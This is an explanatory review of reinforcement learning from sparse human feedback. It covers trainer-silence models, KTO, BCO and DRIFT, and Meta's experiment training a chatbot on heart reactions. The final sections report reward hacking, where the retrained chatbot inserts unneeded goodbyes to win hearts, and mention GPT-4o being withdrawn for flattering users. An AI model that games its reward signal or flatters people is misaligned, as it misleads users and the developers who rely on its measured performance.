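The agent has to combine these odds with what it already believed. Suppose it can go in four directions and only one is right, so the odds that its first choice is correct are 1 to 3. One silence from Jonas makes them even. If the agent keeps making the same choice, a second silence raises the odds to 3 to 1, and a third to 9 to 1.

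Mistakes and inattention weaken the inference. Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteers in their studies misjudged 8.5% of the actions they marked. If Jonas misjudges at that rate, his silence favours "correct" by 2.4 to 1 and his reward by about 11 to 1. Three silences (2.4³, or about 14 to 1) count for slightly more than one reward. If Jonas never misjudges but looks away half the time, silence follows 95% of correct actions and 65% of errors, and the odds from a silence fall to about 1.5 to 1. If somebody never clicks a chatbot's rating button, the odds from their silence are 1 to 1.

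Loftin and colleagues turned this model into an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). For each situation, SABL estimates the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants. It updates these probabilities after every reward, punishment or silence, then takes the most probable action. SABL must be given the trainer's habits in advance, and a wrong assumption about them can be worse than no assumption. An agent that assumes Karin has Jonas's habits will treat her silence after each error as approval.

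A second version, I-SABL, works out the habits during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, it can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. It then chooses the action with the highest score:

score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive for a trainer like Jonas, negative for one like Karin and close to zero for one like Lars.

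### How much trainers differ

To see how people train in practice, Loftin and colleagues ran online studies with a cartoon dog. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of a field, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In two studies, about 100 volunteers completed 227 training sessions. The table compares these sessions with 519 by paid workers on Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

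| Strategy | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Marks most correct actions and most errors | 41% | 86% |
| Marks most correct actions, passes over most errors | 55% | 11% |
| Marks most errors, passes over most correct actions | 3% | 1% |
| Rarely marks anything | 1% | 2% |

Part of the gap comes from recruitment, since the researchers looked for volunteers in two online dog-training communities. In the first study, volunteers with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. The paid workers could earn a bonus if the agent did well, which may have encouraged them to give feedback on everything. The researchers also left out paid sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task, so the true share of people who rarely gave feedback may be higher. The agent's appearance made no significant difference.

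Hardly anyone relied mainly on punishment, the strategy closest to complaint-only feedback. This may have more to do with the setting than with how people prefer to give feedback, because the trainers had agreed to teach and rewarding the dog took no more effort than punishing it. Office workers, by contrast, have no reason to phone when the room is comfortable.

Some trainers also changed their habits partway through. In the first study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions, while in 7% they moved from mostly giving rewards to marking errors as well. One participant began by rewarding every success and later punished mistakes because the dog had "learned" the task. Such a trainer is often silent after an error early on but rarely later, a change that neither SABL nor I-SABL allows for.

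In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that averaged marks as numbers and skipped silences, as TAMER does, and 19% for one that counted each silence as a zero. One likely reason for SABL's lead is that it used only the last mark for each action, so a trainer who hit the wrong key could correct the mistake at once. The lead can't have come from interpreting silences, because this version of SABL assumed trainers were like Lars and so ignored silences too.

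The second study is the better test of whether learning from silence helps, because three-quarters of its sessions began with a trainer who relied on rewards. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. The two learned the first three-quarters of the task about equally fast, presumably because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what a trainer's silence means.

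Loftin and colleagues then simulated a trainer who punished about 90% of errors and rewarded about 10% of correct actions. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted.

| Algorithm | Steps needed | Rewards and punishments needed |
|---|---|---|
| SABL, given the trainer's habits | 51 | 11 |
| I-SABL | 76 | 15 |
| SABL, ignoring silence | 191 | 37 |
| SABL, assuming a trainer who relies on rewards | failed in most runs | – |

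Fifteen marks, mostly complaints, were enough because the algorithm also used the silences between them as feedback. But the simulated trainer watched every step and, apart from a 5% error rate, behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. Silences would be less informative with people who leave the room.

### More than one trainer

If Jonas and Karin train the same agent equally often, together they reward 40% of correct actions and punish 40% of errors. If the agent pools their feedback, it learns nothing from silence, which follows 60% of both correct and wrong actions. If it knows which trainer is watching, each silence again gives odds of 3 to 1 for or against the action being correct, depending on the trainer.

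Trainers also differ in how reliable they are. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Advise, an earlier method that treats each mark as evidence about whether an action is right. Advise assumes a single trainer and must be given that trainer's consistency in advance. The 2025 version accepts marks from several people, estimates each person's reliability as the marks come in, and requests feedback where an answer is expected to be most informative.

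Suppose one trainer is right 90% of the time and another 60%. If the first presses "good" and the second "bad", the odds that the action was right are 9 × (0.4 / 0.6), or 6 to 1, whereas counting votes would give a tie.

Scoring trainers by reliability works when there is one correct behaviour and some trainers are better at recognising it. It is less suitable when trainers want different things. Someone who disagrees with the others on half the questions, for consistent reasons, gets the same score as someone who presses buttons at random. The agent would then ignore both, although the first person's feedback could have taught it what a second type of user wants.

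Trainers can also give less feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an agent that learned from many users' feedback how to take part in an online chat room. Its developers reported problems as the feedback dwindled. This would fit COACH's account, in which praise fades once a behaviour is familiar, but the users may simply have got bored.

### What a reason adds

When the cartoon dog runs the wrong way, "bad" rules out one of four directions. If all four were equally likely, that gives about 0.4 bits of information. "You should have gone left" identifies the right direction and gives 2 bits. If there were only two directions, both messages would give the same information, so an explanation adds more information when there are more alternatives.

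An explanation can also apply to situations the agent hasn't met yet. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) tested this with a simulated teacher. The agent saw a coloured shape and had to choose the speed, energy and direction of a movement. The rules depended on the shape, the colour or both. After a mistake, the teacher might say "no, when you see red squares do it gently", or only "no, do it gently", which left the agent to work out whether the reason was the colour, the shape or both.

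When the teacher always gave the full rule, an agent that used the whole sentence averaged 5 mistakes over 100 situations, while one that used only the "yes" and "no" averaged 10. When the teacher left out the condition for half of the rules, the averages rose to 11 and 16. Approval also helped, since an agent that used the corrections but ignored "yes" averaged 7 mistakes in the full-rule test.

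The comparison probably exaggerates the value of reasons. The yes-or-no agent applied each verdict only to that exact case, so it couldn't work out that a rule covered every shade of red. A better learner might have inferred some of the rules from bare verdicts. The simulated teacher was also never wrong, and the agent that received reasons knew from the start which aspect of the movement each adverb described.

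Trainers can give more than a bare verdict without giving a full explanation. *CueLearner* (2025) uses "relative feedback", in which the trainer picks from a short list of ways to improve the action, much as an office worker says "too hot". It argues that this is more informative than pressing "good" or "bad" and almost as easy. Trainers can also mix verdicts with instructions. In simulations by Hsiung and colleagues, more instructions tended to keep the agent out of prohibited rooms, while more verdicts tended to help it reach the goal. The best compromise was about 70% instructions and 30% verdicts.

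A system can also ask people to explain their preferences. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people compare pairs of imaginary mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Some people also compared the mushrooms feature by feature and described which features had mattered. The system assumed that any feature they didn't mention was irrelevant, and used this to generate extra comparisons. If somebody prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one and mentions only colour, they should also prefer a light green one to a heavy red one. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

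In a study with 36 people, reward models trained on comparisons with reasons needed fewer examples to become accurate than models trained on comparisons alone, especially when only a few features mattered. The study tested reasons only alongside comparisons, so it doesn't show how much a reason would add to a thumbs-down.

The 12 people who gave descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the 12 who only compared mushrooms, but a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. The researchers had also given everyone a scoring rule to follow, so participants always knew why one mushroom was better. Real trainers may not know the reason for their judgments because, as Knox and Stone point out, someone can see that an agent has done badly without being able to tell exactly why.

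The assumption that unmentioned features don't matter can also be wrong. Suppose a diner prefers a hot leek soup to a lukewarm lentil soup and explains only that the lentil was too salty. The system would predict that the diner would also prefer a lukewarm leek soup to a hot lentil one. That may be false, because the diner may care about temperature too.

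## Training language models on single-answer ratings: KTO, BCO and DRIFT

A chatbot's answer is also an action that people can mark as good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on comparisons between answers, without the usual reward model. Two later methods, KTO and BCO, adapt this idea to single ratings, such as a thumbs-up for one answer and a thumbs-down for an answer to a different question. A third, DRIFT, starts from answers that users complained about and has the chatbot write the better answers itself.

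### The implicit reward and DPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a question x. Before training, developers save a copy of the model, called the reference model, which stays fixed. The implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become since then:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that developers often set to 0.1. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. An answer whose probability hasn't changed has a reward of zero.

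*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows why this quantity can stand in for a reward model's score. The usual training method looks for a policy that earns a high reward R but charges it a penalty, β times a measure of how far it has drifted from the reference model. The policy with the best balance is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

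R(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to the same question, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. This leaves the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

DPO loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

DPO uses the same formula as reward models but replaces their scores with the chatbot's own implicit rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO, with almost no tuning, did as well as or better than existing methods that train a separate reward model.

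With a single rating there is no second answer to subtract, so the term with Z(x) does not cancel, much like a diner's acceptance threshold. KTO and BCO therefore compare each answer's implicit reward with a reference point instead of with another answer's reward.

### KTO: gains and losses from a reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point and feel losses more strongly. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, swaps their curve for the logistic function, which is easier to train with:

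loss for a good answer = λ_D × (1 − σ(r − z))

loss for a bad answer = λ_U × (1 − σ(z − r))

The reference point z is the average implicit reward of the answers the model would currently give. Generating enough answers to measure it would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question. It averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero.

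The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers count. Both are 1 by default, which removes the loss aversion that inspired the method. When one kind of rating is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 100 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs, a developer would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15. When avoiding harm, such as toxic answers, matters most, they suggest giving the bad answers more total weight instead.

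To see how one rating changes a model, suppose a question has only two possible answers. The reference model gives A with probability 30% and B with probability 70%, and β and both weights are 1. Before training, both implicit rewards and the reference point are zero. A user then gives A a thumbs-up:

- The loss is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5.
- The loss falls as ln π(A) rises, at a rate of λ_D × β × σ(r − z) × (1 − σ(r − z)) = 0.25.
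- The log-odds of A against B are ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.847. A small rise in the log-odds raises ln π(A) by 0.7 times as much, so the update to the log-odds is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for a step size of 1.
- The new log-odds are −0.672, which makes the probability of A 33.8%.

After the thumbs-up, A has an implicit reward of ln(0.338 / 0.3) = 0.119, B has one of −0.056, and the reference point is 0.003. A thumbs-down would instead have lowered the log-odds of A to −1.022 and its probability to 26.5%. Real training uses much smaller steps and changes parameters that affect many answers at once.

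KTO's update resembles COACH's, except for the factor σ(r − z) × (1 − σ(r − z)), which makes the update smaller the further an answer's reward is from the reference point.

### BCO: predicting the thumb

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as predicting whether an answer will get a thumbs-up. If σ(r) is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, the standard loss for such predictions is −ln σ(r) for a good answer and −ln σ(−r) for a bad one.

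They prove that for a good and a bad answer to the same question, these two losses always add up to more than the DPO loss. Write a for the good answer's reward and b for minus the bad answer's reward. Then:

(1 + e^(−a)) × (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a−b) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

The logarithm of the left side is the sum of the two prediction losses, and the logarithm of 1 + e^(−a−b) is the DPO loss. Training on single ratings therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though nobody compared the answers.

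The ceiling can be far too high. With rewards of 3 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the prediction losses add up to 1.36. BCO brings them closer by subtracting a reference point δ, halfway between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. Here δ is 2, and the sum falls to 0.63. The full loss is:

loss for a good answer = −ln σ(r − δ)

loss for a bad answer = −w(x) × ln σ(δ − r)

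The weight w(x) corrects for differences between the questions that get praise and those that get complaints. It equals the probability that a rating on question x is a thumbs-up divided by the probability that it is a thumbs-down. A small separate model estimates this ratio from the question.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs for writing, and the reverse for coding. Each bad answer is weighted by 4 for writing and 0.25 for coding, so the 20 bad writing answers count as 80 and the 80 bad coding answers count as 20. Good and bad answers then have equal weight within each topic, as the proof requires, but writing has four times the total weight of coding, and complaints about the chatbot's weakest subject count least. Jung and colleagues also tried reweighting the good answers instead, which would favour coding in this example. That version did best in one of three tests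 and worse than no reweighting in another.

Surprising ratings also affect BCO and KTO differently. The table shows how strongly a thumbs-up raises an answer's log-probability when β and the weights are 1.

| Answer's reward minus the reference point | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When someone praises an answer that training has made much less likely, KTO nearly ignores the rating, while BCO makes its largest correction. Ignoring the rating helps if it was a mistake, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct feedback that is hard to learn from.

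### How KTO compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of several sizes on three public collections of comparisons (Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP). GPT-4 then judged the models' answers against example answers from the same data. Some models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good example answers. Among these models, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. The table includes further tests on single datasets.

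| Model | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 to 12 billion parameters | All three collections | No significant difference |
| Llama, 7, 13 and 30 billion, without fine-tuning | All three collections | KTO better; difference significant at 7 and 30 billion |
| Mistral, 7 billion | OpenAssistant | KTO beat the example answers 65% of the time, DPO 60% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | UltraFeedback | KTO solved 53.5% of school maths problems, DPO 40% |
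| Llama, 7 billion, with up to 90% of good answers removed | All three collections | KTO still better than DPO |

When human judges compared the Mistral models' answers with the example answers, the gap was wider: they preferred the KTO model's answers 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62%. KTO's lead without fine-tuning may come partly from length, since models trained with DPO without fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO did worse than DPO on a question-answering test in several languages, where the Zephyr model scored 31.2 with KTO and 36.5 with DPO.

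The run with most of the good answers removed is the closest to learning from complaints. The researchers randomly discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. They still trained DPO on the complete pairs. The run suggests that a model can learn mainly from bad examples, but not that it could learn without any good ones.

The researchers also tried even simpler feedback, giving every preferred answer a score of +1 and every rejected one −1. They trained on these scores with a variant of a standard reinforcement learning method. This matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, though the results depended heavily on the training settings.

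### Ratings made from comparisons

Ethayarajh and colleagues made the ratings for KTO by splitting the comparison pairs in these datasets, not by asking people to rate the answers. They treated the preferred answer in each pair as good and the other as bad, an assumption they call naive. If a diner compares two soups, the split labels one good and the other bad, even if both are excellent or both are terrible.

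Removing good answers at random doesn't solve this, because the remaining labels still come from comparisons. The researchers also trained Mistral on only one answer per question, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate was still 63%, compared with 60% for DPO on full pairs. So KTO can train on one answer from each pair, but someone had to compare both answers to produce the label.

The tests therefore leave out much of what makes real ratings difficult, such as differences in users' thresholds and willingness to click. Splitting pairs also guarantees one good and one bad answer for each question, whereas real thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs may come from different subjects.

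Jung and colleagues tested the last of these problems with simulated ratings. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from several models scored by GPT-4, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Thumbs-ups then came mostly from conversation and writing tasks, and thumbs-downs from factual questions and other standard language tasks. BCO did better with its question weights than without them in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. KTO did not improve the smaller, 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of the three datasets. In one test of that model, adding the reference point and the question weights raised its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.2% to 16.2%.

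This is a harder test than splitting pairs, but a single judge with a fixed threshold supplied every rating. The two papers' results also conflict on the shape of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss, similar to BCO's, its score on the maths problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Jung and colleagues got better results with a logarithmic loss than with KTO's loss. But they used a different reference point and measured how often GPT-4 preferred an answer rather than whether it was correct.

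A more recent comparison favours DPO. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral to write like a particular person. KTO and BCO used the person's own texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. A DPO-based method called CoPE instead generated its own bad examples. The researchers measured how many words each model's text shared with what the person had written. CoPE scored highest on all five tasks, followed by BCO, then KTO. For product reviews, the scores were 0.335, 0.315 and 0.298.

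Imitating only the person's own texts scored 0.319, so the bad examples seem to have done more harm than good. Ma and colleagues blame the overlap between people's tastes, which their method, C-BPO, tries to correct for. Another person's review may be good, and training against it can also suppress what makes it competent. A real thumbs-down is better evidence of a bad answer, so the result may not apply to ordinary ratings.

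### When people prefer different answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when preferences contradict each other, DPO can favour an answer that only a minority prefers, while KTO moves towards the majority's answer.

Take the earlier question with two answers, and suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. DPO's loss is lowest when:

π(A) / π(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) × (0.3 / 0.7)

With β at 1, this ratio is 0.18:0.28, so DPO's best policy gives A 39% of the time and B 61%. Training on the comparisons makes A more likely than it was under the reference model, but B is still more likely because it started with a higher probability.

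For KTO, each comparison becomes one good and one bad rating, so 60% of A's ratings are good and 40% of B's are. With both weights at 1, the average loss is:

1 − 0.2 × (σ(r(A) − z) − σ(r(B) − z))

The only way to lower this is to widen the gap between A and B. One update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of A from 30% to 31.1%, and after about 18 such updates A is more likely than B. The current version of the theorem states only that each update makes A more likely relative to B. In this example, though, continued training keeps pushing the probability of A towards 100%. A majority of 51% would have the same effect, but more slowly.

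BCO falls between the two. Its loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 60% for A and 40% for B, which corresponds to a 49% probability of giving A.

The contrast with DPO depends heavily on β. The table gives the probability of answer A after full training:

| Method | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 30% |
| DPO | 39% | 96% |
| BCO | 49% | 99.9% |
| KTO | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

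At 0.1, the value that Ethayarajh and colleagues used for both DPO and KTO, DPO also gives nearly everybody A. It would favour B only if the reference model gave B at least 58 times as often as A. Developers usually stop training long before a model reaches these limits, and real questions have far more than two possible answers.

The theorem also assumes that good and bad ratings have equal weight. If the reference model gives A only 10% of the time and bad ratings count double, KTO's first update makes A less likely, even though most people prefer it. The "majority" in the theorem is a majority of ratings rather than people. If people who prefer A rate half as often as those who prefer B, they supply only 30 ratings for every 40 from B's supporters, and KTO shifts the model towards B.

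Under KTO's limit, the 60% of users who prefer A always get it, and the 40% who prefer B never get B. With DPO at a β of 1, users who prefer B get it 61% of the time, but only 48% of all users get the answer they prefer, compared with KTO's 60%.

This makes sense if the ratings for B are mistakes, and Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's handling of noisy feedback as an advantage. But if 40% of people really want B, KTO trains the model to go against their preference. As with the chilli soup, telling the two cases apart would take repeated ratings from the same people. The researchers acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. They add that cheap ratings could make it easier to train different models for different users.

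### DRIFT: learning from complaints in conversation

Chatbot users often express dissatisfaction by replying instead of pressing a button. They might write "that's too long" or repeat the question with more detail. *DRIFT* (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training), by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), trains a model on these reactions.

DRIFT used WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 had inferred the users' reactions from what they wrote, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. It found satisfaction in 5% of the conversations, dissatisfaction in 12%, and neither in most.

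DRIFT turns each complaint into a pair for DPO. The rejected answer is the one the user complained about, and the chosen answer is a new one that the model in training writes after seeing the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to improve. After training on all the pairs, the improved model writes new answers for the next round.

Nobody checks that the new answer is better. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough training step improves the model on average, but the proof assumes that some minimum share of the new answers are better and that learning from those answers moves the model in a useful direction.

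The DRIFT experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model first trained on 491 conversations in which ChatGPT had revised an answer and satisfied the user. The experiments compared DRIFT with SPIN and iterative DPO. SPIN treats answers that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. Iterative DPO has the model write both answers, one before and one after seeing the complaint. The table gives results after two rounds, with the smaller model first. SPIN used about 4,000 examples and the other two methods about 11,000, because satisfied users were rarer than dissatisfied ones.

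| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 / 55.1 | 37.7% / 36.7% | 39.7% / 43.6% |
| 491 revised answers only | 49.1 / 54.9 | 42.7% / 40.3% | 42.1% / 45.8% |
| SPIN | 37.9 / 44.0 | 20.6% / 18.6% | 29.0% / 30.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 46.2 / 51.4 | 35.8% / 32.9% | 37.1% / 37.9% |
| DRIFT | 51.7 / 58.3 | 46.6% / 45.3% | 42.7% / 44.9% |

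DRIFT raised both models' scores on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, by about three points. The gains on AlpacaEval are less convincing. After DRIFT, the smaller model's answers to the WildBench questions were 10% longer than the original model's, and the larger model's were 22% longer. Language models acting as judges often give long answers higher scores. When AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, most of the smaller model's gain comes from training on the 491 revised answers, and the larger model did slightly worse after DRIFT than after training on those answers alone.

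DRIFT's lead over iterative DPO also depends on the amount of data. When both methods used about 4,000 examples, two rounds of iterative DPO gave the larger model a higher AlpacaEval win rate than two rounds of DRIFT did, with or without the length adjustment. On a different model, Gemma 3 12B, the WildBench score rose by one point in the first round of DRIFT and lost nearly all of that gain in the second.

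The words of the complaints seem to have mattered little. When the smaller model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint or the instruction to improve, its WildBench score was 51.0 instead of 51.7. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the rejected answers poorly but no user had complained about them, with WildBench scores of 50.3 and 59.3. The benefit may therefore come from contrasting the model's own answers with weaker ones, however the weaker ones are identified. Training against ChatGPT answers that nobody had complained about would show how much the complaints contributed.

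Wang and colleagues did not compare DRIFT with KTO or BCO, although both could learn from the same labels without having to generate better answers. With 4,478 satisfied and 10,632 dissatisfied conversations, KTO's rule would give each good answer between 2.4 and 3.6 times the weight of a bad one. The study also used a fixed set of old conversations, so it doesn't show how people would react to the retrained model. A company that trains a deployed chatbot on its users' reactions can observe this.

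DRIFT also pools all users' complaints. If one user objects that an explanation of mortgages is too technical and another objects that a similar one is too basic, both explanations become rejected answers. The model learns to avoid both, but it doesn't learn which user wanted a simpler explanation and which wanted a more technical one.

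## Chatbots trained on user reactions: Meta AI and ChatGPT

Companies that run chatbots can train them on the reactions of millions of users and then see how people react to the retrained version. Meta described one such experiment in detail in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

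### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to react with an emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more "Love" (heart) reactions. People give a heart to about 0.1% of messages, so whether a message gets one provides at most 0.011 bits of information on average.

The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to collect, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. The odds of staying were 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of messages that got a heart, 5% higher for the same rise in thumbs-ups and 7% lower for the same rise in thumbs-downs. These differences are small. If 30% of users would otherwise stay,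 8% higher odds would raise the figure to 31.6%. The comparison adjusted for how many prompts people had sent, but it can't show that hearts reflect good answers. Cheerful people may give more hearts and also stay longer, whatever the chatbot writes.

Han and colleagues then built a reward model called P[Love], which predicts whether a message will get a heart. They used a million conversations, 100,000 of which ended in a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label, using the same kind of loss as BCO.

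As with other kinds of silence, a label of 0 doesn't mean that the user disliked the response. The chance of a heart is a product of two things:

P(heart) = P(user loves the response) × P(user presses the heart, having loved it)

Suppose people love 20% of the responses in chats about their feelings and press the heart on one in twenty of those. In chats about computer code, they love 40% of the responses but press the heart on only one in a thousand of the ones they love. Hearts then appear on 1% of the responses about feelings and 0.04% of the responses about code. A model that predicts hearts will score the responses about feelings 25 times higher, although people loved them half as often.

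### How well P[Love] predicts

The researchers tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after the training period. It scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

Han and colleagues also checked whether P[Love] could forecast how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They had ten versions that Meta had already tested on users answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged each version's scores. The correlation between these averages and the rates of heart reactions in the live tests was 0.95. With only ten versions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. They suggest using the score, along with other checks, to block releases that users would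 like less.

However, nobody had trained those ten versions to score well on P[Love]. A reward model can predict reactions to ordinary answers and still fail once a chatbot learns to exploit its mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Meta's role-playing characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to a reward model trained on comparisons of real users' chats, the twelfth version beat its predecessor about 70% of the time, but people used it less in the live test. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

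Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on ratings of unrelated answers can choose between two answers to the same question. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But as in the tests of KTO, the labels came from people who had seen both answers, so the result doesn't show how well training on users' heart reactions would work.

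### Three weightings and a live test

To train the chatbot, the researchers combined P[Love] with two reward models based on expert annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. The usual penalty kept it close to the original model. The three versions differed only in the weight on P[Love], with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

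Meta then randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
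| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive version runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts. For the moderate version it runs from 7 to 187, so the true effect could be close to zero. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, although one person may give many hearts. If these repeat hearts doubled the variance, the moderate version's 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant, but the aggressive version's 28% increase would be.

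Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the 16% loss to about 2% without changing any answer. The difference between scores is more useful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

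Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse, so P[Love] sometimes penalised proper refusals. Removing such cases from the training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the safety reward instead. They write that the chatbot maintained helpfulness and safety, but only the moderate version roughly maintained its helpfulness.

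### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The retrained chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version therefore added closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to conversations that weren't over. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both retrained versions ended answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

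This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because it didn't repeat its goodbyes, but its use of "bye" still nearly tripled.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used it in an extra 2.1% of messages. If each of those messages was twice as likely to get a heart, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2%, not 28%. The warmer tone and farewells without the word "bye" probably explain more.

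Goodbyes could also have raised the rate of hearts by shortening conversations, because Meta measured hearts per prompt rather than per user. Suppose somebody sends ten prompts and gives one heart at the end. If the chatbot gets them to leave after eight and they still give one heart, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, a 25% increase.

### Results by type of conversation

Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. People were already most likely to give hearts in emotional conversations like these.

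The breakdown shows that the average can mostly reflect a small part of what people use the chatbot for. Suppose chats about feelings make up 5% of prompts but get half of the hearts. If hearts in those chats rise by 56% and nothing changes elsewhere, the overall rise is 28%. The other 95% of answers could have become worse without affecting the result, because most of them never got a heart. The breakdown doesn't show which users liked the change, since the same person may ask for both relationship advice and a spreadsheet formula.

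Someone who finds the new tone irritating can't express that through the rate of heart reactions. If they never gave hearts before, their count stays at zero. Counting thumbs-downs as well would help, but as with the chilli soup, you can't tell from pooled figures that two groups want different things.

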